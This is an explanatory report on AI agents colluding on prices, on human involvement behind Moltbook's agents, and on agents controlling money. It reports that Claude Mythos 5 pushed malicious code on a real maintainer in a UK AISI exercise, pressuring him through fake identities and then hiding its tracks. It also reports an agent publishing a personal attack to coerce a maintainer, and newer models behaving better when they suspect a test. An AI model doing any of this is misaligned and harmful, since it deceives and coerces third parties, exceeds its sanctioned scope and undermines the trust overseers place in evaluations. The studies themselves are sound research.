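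Researchers disagree about how much instructions affect collusion. The wording of instructions greatly changed how GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. But *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) finds that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, tend to collude largely regardless of the firm's instructions. It also finds that their written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether they are colluding. It therefore proposes that agents pass tests of their behaviour before firms let them make market decisions.

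All these results come from simulated markets. Keppo and colleagues think language-model pricing is too recent to have produced large-scale public data. The nearest field evidence concerns older software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

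### When the agents can talk

Agents that can exchange messages often propose explicit deals. In July 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machine businesses, let competing agents email one another. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one run, in which every agent paid $1.50 for a bottled drink. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent per bottle for the chance to win every customer who compared prices.

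Across all runs, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors anyway. An agreement between agents thus doesn't guarantee that prices will stay high, because without a credible punishment, an agent can gain by being the first to break it.

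Some models form cartels much more readily than others. In other business simulations, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Claude Fable 5, compared with 4 of 12 with Claude Opus 4.8. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* tested 2025 models in simulated auctions with an optional chat channel. The share of games with strong signs of collusion ranged from 19% for Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4. Another language model, o3, judged the games from their logs, so the ranking is less certain than the percentages make it look. Agents may also be able to communicate in ways that people reading their messages would not notice, which would make an explicit agreement look tacit.

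### From prices to attention and reputation

None of these experiments let agents with different owners trade endorsements. The buyers and sellers who colluded in Ren and colleagues' shopping simulation were on the same side from the start. The case for collusion over attention and reputation therefore depends mainly on comparing incentives.

In some ways the incentives to collude are stronger. An agent that stops promoting its partner saves only the cost of promotion, whereas a seller that cuts its price always wins extra sales. If promotion has cost c and gives the partner benefit b, the threshold is c / b. When an agent only has to like or share a post, c is close to zero. If the cost in the earlier example fell from 2 to 0.1, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.02, and almost any prospect of meeting again would be enough. Where promotion earns money, as it can with the tokens that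 agents promote on Moltbook, b may be larger and the threshold lower still.

Agents that promote one another can also punish more precisely than sellers can. Likes and shares are often public, so an agent can see which partner fails to reciprocate and drop it while still supporting the others. A seller that retaliates with a price cut hurts every competitor, including those that kept to the high price. A ring of agents that promote one another may therefore not have the difficulty that four or five sellers had in the pricing experiments.

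Other differences make collusion less likely. A seller in these simulations sees its profit after every round, but an agent can rarely tell which endorsement brought it new followers, and a reputation takes time to build. The attention an agent gets also depends partly on how much others are promoted, so if every agent in a feed promotes a partner, the promotions largely cancel out. A platform can also discourage collusion by removing accounts that trade endorsements.

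Platforms also sell attention through advertising auctions, where the evidence is more directly relevant. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. The highest bidder won and paid its bid, so competition should have pushed bids up to the item's full value. When the instructions emphasised that lower bids mean higher profits, the agents often bid well below that value and earned an average of 11.5% of it per auction. They earned only 0.6% when the instructions emphasised that higher bids win more often. The test was small, with 12 runs for each version of the instructions, but it suggests that agents buying advertising space for different owners could hold down the price they pay.

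### Whether copies of one model can collude

Competing firms that buy pricing agents from different vendors may still end up using the same underlying model. Cao and Hu (2026) analyse this case mathematically in *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*. They describe the model by the strength of its bias towards recommending high prices and by how closely its output follows that bias. If both are high, two sellers that consult the model will tend to get the same recommendation to charge high prices, even if neither agent reacts to the other.

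Lee found such agreement in an experiment that placed inexpensive models from four companies in markets with four sellers, running each of 11 combinations 20 times. In the first round, with no history to react to, every Gemini agent charged 3.00 and every Claude agent charged 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. As with the thousand copies that give the same opinion, no agent's choice depended on another's, so this was not collusion.

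Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets then stayed at 3.00. The monopoly price was 2.05, and at 3.00 each seller earned less than half what it would have under competition. In their notes, the agents still described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A cartel that understood its market would have lowered the price, so a shared habit is the better explanation.

The agents' behavior is harder to classify in later rounds. Up to round 30, Gemini agents responded to about half of a rival's new undercuts by lowering their own price, so the agents' choices clearly depended on one another. After round 30, Gemini agents did so only 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek agents settled a few cents lower and took more of the profit, mostly without retaliation. High prices therefore lasted largely because agents had stopped reacting, not because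 of a threat of punishment. The evidence for a fear of price wars is stronger for GPT-4, because prices changed when Fish and colleagues altered the agents' notes.

Simpler trading software can fall into a similar pattern. Fortune reported on a study in which trading bots settled into cautious behaviour even when more aggressive trades looked more profitable. The study called this "artificial stupidity". Itay Goldstein, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune that the pattern was good for the bots in the long run.

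On average, mixing different models made no significant difference in Lee's markets, which suggests that sameness is not the main reason for high prices. All-Claude and all-Gemini markets captured 79% and 72% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, while markets with two Claude and two Gemini agents captured 92%. Only the markets with one agent from each of the four companies were significantly less profitable than the average single-model market. Keppo and colleagues recommend policies that promote a diversity of algorithms, but when they paired a larger model with a smaller one, prices stayed almost as high as with two equal models. Using the same model makes it easier for agents to arrive at a common price, but agents using different models can also do so.

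The distinction hardly matters to buyers, who pay the same high price either way. Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should look at prices and conduct, because nobody can reliably establish how a language model reached its decision. But the law generally requires an agreement, which is why Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion". Owners may also have an agreement even if their agents don't. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning to companies not to adopt pricing software on the understanding that others in the industry are using it and that it will help stabilise prices.

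## Whether agents or people are behind the activity

In the pricing experiments, researchers wrote the agents' instructions and could read their notes, so they knew what people had asked for and what the agents had added. Anyone watching agents on a public platform usually has only the posts, which rarely show whether agents or people are behind the activity.

Influence is **directed** if a person decided that an audience should be influenced, even if agents wrote every word, as in the campaign simulations. It is **undirected** if the operator set some other goal and the agent turned to persuading or pressuring people as a way of reaching it. In early 2026, many people believed that agents were posting on Moltbook on their own initiative, when there was good reason to suspect that their owners were behind the posts. In July 2026, a British government test produced a well-documented case of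 undirected influence.

### Why Moltbook looked autonomous

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026 for AI agents only. People could post only through an agent, typically one running on a software framework called OpenClaw. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how these agents worked. A timer called the "heartbeat" activated each agent at intervals of at least four hours. The agent then read the site, decided whether to post or comment, and became inactive until the next cycle. A file called SOUL.md described the agent's personality, and another, SKILL.md, contained the platform's instructions, including suggestions for what to write about. An owner could therefore set up an agent once and leave it to post for days.

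More than 150,000 agents registered on the site within 72 hours, and by 31 January they were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day. They discussed their own consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos against humanity and seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". The posts could easily be read as the agents' own initiative, because the site's rules appeared to allow only agents to post.

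People could influence the activity on the site in several ways. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found the site's database unsecured and saw that about 17,000 human accounts operated the claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that the same weakness let people post as any agent they liked. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. Some of the language that seemed most telling came from the platform. Agents often wrote about "my human", and SKILL.md suggested that they share something they had helped their human with.

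None of this shows who wrote any particular post. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studied about 47,000 posts from the first three days, concluded that the question was "fundamentally ambiguous". Li thought the timing of the posts could answer it.

### Measuring the rhythm of posts

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who steps in to prompt it will break the rhythm. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean:

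CoV = σ / μ

Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between its posts. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.71 hours, so the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.18. A second agent leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. The mean is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 5.2 hours and the CoV is 1.30. Both agents posted five times in 16 hours, but only the second agent's timing looks as if a person posted in a short session and came back the next day.

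Li excluded comments from the calculation, because agents often comment in reaction to others, and included only agents with at least five posts. This left 9,838 agents, about 18% of the total.

| CoV | Li's category | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3–0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5–1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0–2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
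| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. By that classification, 15.3% of the classifiable agents were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced.

### What else makes timing irregular

The heartbeat only sets when an agent wakes, and the agent may then decide not to post. If it posts on each waking with a fixed probability p, the expected result is

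CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts half the times it wakes would score about 0.71, which puts it in the mixed category even if no person intervened. It would score below 0.5 only if it posted more than three-quarters of the times it woke. Li's 15.3% may therefore leave out many agents that kept to their schedule but were selective about posting.

Agents that respond to events are a bigger problem. An owner can set an agent to post whenever a certain price moves or a news story appears, so its posts follow no regular schedule. If the events arrive at random but at a steady average rate, the CoV is about 1. If they come in bursts, as news does, the CoV is higher and the agent is classified as human-influenced.

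Human-directed posts can also be mistaken for an agent's own. If a person writes a message and has a script publish it every four hours, the CoV will be near zero. Li acknowledges that an operator may have an agent post promotional material at heartbeat intervals. A low CoV is therefore evidence that an account posts on a schedule, but it doesn't show that an agent chose what to say.

Li looked at two other signs of human involvement that should accompany irregular timing, the agent's wording (such as promotional phrases) and the profile of the Twitter account that owned it. Neither was significantly associated with timing, and the strength of the association was 0.04 for both on a scale from 0 to 1. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different kinds of human involvement, but it could equally mean that some don't capture human involvement at all.

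When Li grouped the posts by meaning, irregular posters dominated the groups of spam and promotion. This gives the timing measure some support, but one of these groups was 118 copies of the same message, which a script could have sent unattended.

### The 44-hour shutdown

Because the other signals are uninformative, the method depends mostly on a chance event, the shutdown that followed the security breach. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours and came back on 3 February. The restart cancelled the agents' access credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected people who were actively running their agents to notice first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

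This is weaker confirmation than it looks. If every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, an early return shows that the owner was paying attention, not necessarily that the owner dictated the posts. Li also reports that agents with regular timing made up 47.9% of those active in the first days after the restart, up from 9.2% in the days around the shutdown. Li's explanation is that heartbeat agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before their owners did. Both figures may be right, since they cover different periods, but the two explanations contradict each other. The check gives the method little support, because it would have counted in the method's favor whichever group came back first.

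The shutdown can also distort the scores. An agent that posted every four hours, except for one 48-hour interruption among twenty gaps, would have a CoV of 1.55, well inside the human-influenced range. Analysts have to remove that gap before classifying agents over the full fourteen days. The length of the window also matters. Li found that extending it from ten days to fourteen lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, because agents that had looked regular turned out not to be, but an influx of new, more regular agents almost cancelled this drop.

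The percentages are best read as a rough division of agents by how they posted. They give good reason to doubt that most of Moltbook ran on heartbeats alone, but we can't use them to determine whether a given agent had a person behind it.

### Where the viral themes began

For each of six themes that had made headlines, Li found the earliest post containing the relevant keywords, checked the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

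| Theme | First author's timing | Drop after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human origin |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human origin |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human origin |
| "My human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
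| Secret language | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

No theme began with a clearly regular agent, which undercuts the claim that machines came up with these ideas by themselves but does not establish that people invented them. Regular agents were a small minority, so if six themes had each started with a randomly chosen agent, often none would have started with a regular one. The decline of all six themes after the restart is also weak evidence of human origin, because fads decline anyway and the theme that Li attributes to the platform's suggestions declined too. Li argues that the founding post of Crustafarianism, which announced that 63 "Prophet seats" remained, reads like human comic writing, but language models can easily write such posts when their instructions or feed prompt them to.

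The agents seldom built on what others had started, and seem to have acted more like separate broadcasters than a society organising itself. Threads opened by irregular posters drew more comments than those opened by regular posters, an average of 24 against 15, but their replies lost the character of the opening post faster. Half of it was gone after 0.58 levels of reply, compared with 0.72 for regular posters. Only 267 threads went two or more levels deep. Agents almost never commented on the posts of those who had commented on theirs, with about 1% of links in the comment network running in both directions.

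### Many accounts, few owners

Common control of several accounts is easier to detect than a person's involvement in a single post. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of the site's total. Nearly all of those with a usable timestamp date from one day, 5 February. At least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart.

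The four accounts commented within seconds of each other, on average about twelve minutes after a post appeared, which suggests one program working through a list. Unrelated scripts watching for new posts might also comment close together, but probably sooner after the post appeared. Li concludes that a single person ran all four accounts. However, their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li thinks could mean several operators or deliberately varied prompts. This variety is weak evidence either way, since a language model can vary its wording on request. The accounts were highly automated and probably also directed by a person, so the degree of automation is little help in identifying who decided on the campaign.

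Three of the four names appear again in *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a study of 27,269 Moltbook agents over nine days. SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan wrote three of the site's four highest-scoring posts, which called on agents to break free of human control. The four posts had between 585,000 and 731,000 points each, though no more than about 10,000 agents were active on the site in any one day. Another post in the same data explained how to exploit the voting system by sending many votes at once. The scores are therefore very unlikely to reflect the approval of separate agents, and the apparent support for a machine uprising was probably the result of rigged voting.

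Zhang and colleagues also searched the whole site for agents that appeared to share an owner. They looked for names that followed a pattern, activity at the same times, and duplicate content. They found 3,734 agents with such signs, or 13.7% of the total. The largest group of similar names had 141 numbered variants. In 160 pairs of agents, both agents were active during more than half of the times when either was. The largest operation posted the same instruction for minting tokens 2,411 times under 136 names.

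The 13.7% could be too high, because agents with the same default heartbeat may wake together even if they have different owners, and unrelated people may pick similar names. It could also be too low, because an owner who chose distinct names and had a model vary the text would leave none of the three signs. The Wiz database is better evidence of ownership because it recorded who registered each agent, and it implies that far more agents share an owner. But most of the 1.5 million registered agents never posted, so its ratio of 88 agents per person may not hold for the active ones.

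Activity on Moltbook also rose and fell with working hours in North America and Europe. Zhang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that people ran most agents interactively, since software can run at any hour. But an agent running on a laptop stops when its owner closes the laptop, which could explain part of the pattern even if the agent was acting on its own.

### An agent that put pressure on a stranger

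Moltbook's observers had timestamps, names and text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated its own agents in the summer of 2026. It had the instructions, the complete logs and the models' written reasoning, so it could establish what people had and had not asked for.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Across ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026),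 Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 chose an open-source software project unrelated to the exercise and submitted malicious code to it. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

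The agent used its fake identities in a small version of a familiar influence tactic, in which one party poses as several independent people who agree. AISI had not told the agent to persuade anyone. The agent was trying to get a piece of data, and winning over the maintainer was a step towards that. One agent ran all the fake accounts, so this was not coordination among agents.

Some agents did coordinate between runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these accounts. AISI was testing the agents separately and had not planned for them to help one another, so this is a rare real-world example of agents coordinating through traces left in a shared environment without a person directing them.

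The exercise pushed the agents towards unusual measures. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports Anthropic's finding that an error in the instructions put the intended route off limits, making an honest solution very difficult or impossible. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. But in some runs the agents had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended and still acted outside it.

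The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters began to attack real targets. This is a fair criticism of the set-up, and AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access. But the lack of restrictions doesn't mean that anyone directed the agents to attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and similar ones to poor operational security, but also to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task and to "motivated reasoning".

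### Did the model take the maintainer for a fiction?

During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas". If it had good reason to think they were characters in the exercise, the case would be little evidence of how it treats real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) announced the results of an inquiry into this and related questions. The full account is in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

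When an agent works for a long time, its software condenses the history into a summary so that the model can continue. This gave the researchers a convenient place to intervene:

1. They took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
2. They added up to sixteen clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
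3. They let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access, 25 times for each number of clarifications they tried.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all sixteen clarifications. Once it had about four clarifications, though, its answers to the direct questions described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and Mythos 5 still went ahead with the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

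The model gave the right answer when asked and attacked anyway, so a simple misunderstanding cannot explain its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the reasons it gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. One was that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools, which is true of many human programmers. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which allowed the task to go on. The researchers describe this as motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured models that finish their tasks, though they call their evidence for that cause indirect.

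Other models had the same inconsistency to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that a real person would be harmed. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

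### What changed in newer models

The replays all start from one incident, so AISI's researchers also built 100 varied, fully simulated scenarios to see whether it was a fluke. In each, an agent faces a hard security challenge and could attack an uninvolved outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

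| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
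| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so it might attempt delivery if it were easier. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs, even though most of them ended early because the model reached the limit of how much text it could hold in memory, so its 8% rate is probably an underestimate.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. Constantin reports that they also started the attack much less often in the company's own replays. But the newer models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that holds back because it has recognised the test may not hold back elsewhere, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement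 is real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the difference.

In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may overstate what it would do to real people. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. All of the tests were security challenges, and an agent that sells products or manages a social media account may behave quite differently.

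### The MJ Rathbun case

In an earlier case, which was not a test, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to coerce him into reversing the decision, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science blog.

This case closely resembles the AISI incident. Both involved a coding task, a person who stood in the way, and an attempt to influence that person by illegitimate means. Here the pressure was public and targeted the maintainer's reputation. Anthropic describes the agent as autonomous and treats the case as a real-world warning sign of the failures it studies in simulations.

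The evidence of autonomy differs, however, because AISI could check its agent's instructions and follow its reasoning step by step, whereas the article about the maintainer would look the same if the agent's owner had asked for it. An owner can also influence whether an agent writes such an article without asking for one, because OpenClaw agents take their personality from a file that the owner can edit. For example, telling an agent never to back down may make it more likely to attack someone, even if the owner never ordered an attack.

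## What agents can do with money they control

Mythos 5 and MJ Rathbun pressured people only by writing to them or about them. An agent with money can also buy attention, or pay for help from people and other agents who don't share its goal. How long it can keep spending depends on who else has access to the money.

### How an agent comes to hold funds

An agent controls funds if its software can spend them without a person approving each payment. In the simplest arrangement, an operator gives the agent a budget from the operator's own account, such as up to $50 a day for advertising, and can lower the limit at any time. An agent can also use a card number or an access key to spend from a payment account. The account still belongs to a person or company, who can cancel the agent's access, and the bank or payment company can freeze the account.

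A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require a bank. It has a public address that anyone can send money to and a private key, a secret number that authorises payments out. The network accepts any payment signed with the key, whether the signer is a person or a program. This makes it easy to give an agent a wallet but hard to show that only the agent controls it. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* points out that an agent's creator usually has the same key and passwords as the agent, so the agent's followers can't tell which of the two acted.

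Nous Research, an AI developer, and a partner team tried to shut the creators out of an agent called TEE_HEE, which posted on X every thirty minutes:

1. They ran its software in a protected environment whose contents even the machine's owner could not read or change.
2. The software generated the wallet's private key there, so the developers never saw it.
3. It changed the passwords to the agent's email and X accounts and removed the phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions that could let someone back in.
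4. The hardware issued a signed certificate, which outsiders could compare with the published code.

After seven days, the software gave the developers the account passwords. Before then, they could still stop the agent from spending by switching off the machine. They also had to trust the outside service that ran the language model. Secure hardware can show that nobody but the agent signed a payment, but people still wrote the code that determined what the agent would do with its money.

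### What money can buy

Money can increase an agent's influence in several ways:

- **Advertising** puts a message in front of people who don't follow the agent.
- **Followers and engagement** make an account or a post look popular.
- **Computing time** pays for a better model or for more copies of the agent.
- **Payments to people** can buy posts from genuine accounts, or actions that software can't carry out, such as putting up posters.
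- **Rewards to other agents** can buy their likes, shares and recommendations.

The last two also bring in participants who have no interest in the campaign. In the earlier example of two agents promoting each other, each promotion left the promoter 2 worse off and the promoted agent 5 better off, and cooperation lasted only if both expected to meet again. With money, one agent can pay the other 3 for a single promotion. The buyer gains 2 and the seller gains 1, even if they never deal with each other again. One side still has to trust the other to deliver, unless a third party or a program holds the payment until the post appears.

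Holders of a token have a reason to promote it even if nobody pays them to, because they gain on paper when its price rises. The best-documented case of an agent involved in such a scheme began in 2024.

### Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

In March 2024 Andy Ayrey, a web designer in New Zealand, set up a website where two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talked to each other continuously. According to Solana's *Slop World*, one conversation produced a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene image from the early web. Ayrey then trained a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on his own conversations with Claude. That summer he gave it an account on X under the name Truth Terminal.

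Truth Terminal posted crude jokes, thoughts about its own existence and frequent references to goatse. The investor Marc Andreessen noticed the bot in July. It wrote that it could use money for its own processor, "AI tunings", financial security and a token of appreciation for its creator, Ayrey (DL News, *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*). Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin, which he described as an unconditional research grant to the bot and Ayrey.

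On 10 October an anonymous user of Pump.fun, a site for creating tokens, launched Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, named after a phrase in Truth Terminal's posts. It was a memecoin, a token with no business behind it whose price depends on how many people want it. Someone tagged the bot, which endorsed the token the same day as "a funny meme that has people excited", as quoted in Know Your Meme's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)*. Many people came to believe that the bot had created the token, but Ayrey said it had not.

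The decisions behind the episode were divided as follows:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| What the posts said | The model, often in reply to people |
| Which posts appeared | Ayrey, at least in part |
| Launching GOAT | An anonymous user |
| Giving the bot GOAT tokens | Traders |
| What happened to the bot's wallet | Ayrey |

Accounts differ on how much Ayrey controlled the bot's posts. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, said the bot was autonomous and generated its content independently. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reported that Ayrey approved the posts before they appeared, and its writer guessed that he had also nudged the bot towards Andreessen. According to DL News, Ayrey confirmed that he monitored the posts and said he had deleted only two. In CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said he chose among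 the model's possible continuations and steered towards the novel ones.

The Information wrote that the bot promoted GOAT without prompting from Ayrey. That fits the other accounts, since he could have let an endorsement through without asking for it. But Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that people who had bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it to draw attention to their investment. An agent that answers strangers can end up serving a campaign its operator did not plan.

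Traders also got a wallet address from the bot and sent nearly two million GOAT tokens to it, according to Blockworks. These gifts made Truth Terminal famous as the first AI millionaire, but Ayrey controlled the wallet. In a post that IQ.wiki reproduces, he promised to transfer the wallet to a trust or similar body and to leave the tokens alone until that body had a transparent way of making decisions.

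### How attention and price fed each other

GOAT's rise followed a loop:

1. Truth Terminal's posts attracted followers and gave someone the idea for a token.
2. Buyers of the token urged the bot to mention it.
3. The endorsement brought in more buyers, who pushed up the price.
4. The rising price became a story in its own right, which drew more attention to both the bot and the token.
5. The bot's larger audience made its next mention more valuable, so other people created tokens, sent it some and asked for the same treatment.

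The fourth step was probably the most important. A few days after the launch, an X account known for alarmist posts about AI wrote that Andreessen had sent an agent money "to help it escape into the wild" and that the agent had since spawned a token worth $150 million. DL News reported that the token's price had doubled by the end of that day, as users who had misread the post spread the story that the bot had made its own coin. The price peaked at $1.36 on 17 November, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus*, giving all the tokens a combined value of about $1.3 billion.

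Whether such a loop grows or fades depends on how strongly each half responds to the other. Suppose that a 1% rise in attention raises the price by a%, and a 1% rise in price raises attention by b%. One trip around the loop then multiplies a small initial change by a × b. If the product is below 1, each round is weaker than the last, and the total effect is

1 / (1 − ab)

times the first push. With invented values of a = 2 and b = 0.4, the product is 0.8, so the price ends up rising five times as much as it did at first. If b is 0.6, the product is 1.2 and each round is stronger than the last.

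Growth of that kind can't continue, because once most potential buyers have heard the story, a further price rise brings in few new ones. Rival tokens also compete for the same buyers. The loop then reverses, as a falling price makes the token less interesting and holders sell. In 2026, CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* listed GOAT at 99% below its peak, with a market value of about $14 million.

A high token price also doesn't guarantee an equivalent amount of money to spend. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and large sales push the price down. Truth Terminal's 1.93 million GOAT were about 0.19% of the supply, so a $100 million rise in the token's market value added about $193,000 to its holdings on paper. These holdings were at one point valued at more than $832,000, but someone had to sell them to turn them into money, and Ayrey decided whether to do so.

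The loop could build lasting influence only if the agent spent its gains on reaching more people. Ayrey instead made a filter that reduced the agent's interactions with crypto promoters, and in January 2025 he set up a foundation through which human custodians could sign contracts for it. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey later sold the agent's holdings of another token, Fartcoin, in a private sale on the condition that the buyers hold them "responsibly". People therefore controlled the spending, the one step that could have let the agent finance its own growth.

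The order of events fits the loop but doesn't show how much the bot contributed. People created thousands of tokens in its honour, according to Solana, and only a few became famous. Fartcoin reached $2.4 billion, but studying only GOAT and Fartcoin leaves out the many tokens that never became famous. A better test would compare tokens the bot endorsed with similar ones it didn't.

It is also unclear whether gifts led to Truth Terminal's endorsements. It once posted about a token after an account threatened to throw Truth Terminal into a bathtub with a microwave. A model that responds to such a threat may respond to almost any persistent message, with or without money.

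### Moltbook's token economy

On Moltbook, tokens were a mass activity. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, analysed 2.19 million posts from the site's first two months and found that 62.8% were token operations, nearly all of them "minting", which means claiming newly created tokens. Most used a protocol called MBC-20, which outside developers had adapted from a similar scheme for Bitcoin:

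1. Someone publishes a post that creates a token, with a name and a maximum supply.
2. An agent publishes a short line of code that claims, for example, 100 units of a token called CLAW.
3. A separate website reads the posts and credits the units to that agent.
4. If the agent links a cryptocurrency wallet, it can turn the credit into tokens that people can trade.

The token posts thus served as entries in a ledger, and only 8.2% of them received a comment, compared with 61.3% of posts in ordinary language. Until an agent links a wallet, its balance also depends on the website that keeps the count, so the agent has a claim to tokens but no key to spend them.

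Ayan counted 115,648 agents that made token posts and 62,402 that conversed. Only 3.6% of all agents did both. A second count in the same study differs slightly. On the busiest day, 9 February, token operations made up 96% of the 371,221 posts, so the site's total greatly overstated how much agents were conversing.

Agents that both minted tokens and held conversations tended to move from minting to talking. Of those with usable timestamps, 58% published a token post first. Among the 2,436 that stayed active for at least a week, 59% devoted a larger share of their later posts to conversation, while 19% moved the other way. Ayan suggests that owners may have started with the easy task of minting and then given their agents something else to do, perhaps because minting had become less rewarding. The posts can't show why the shift happened, or whether any agent changed without its owner's direction.

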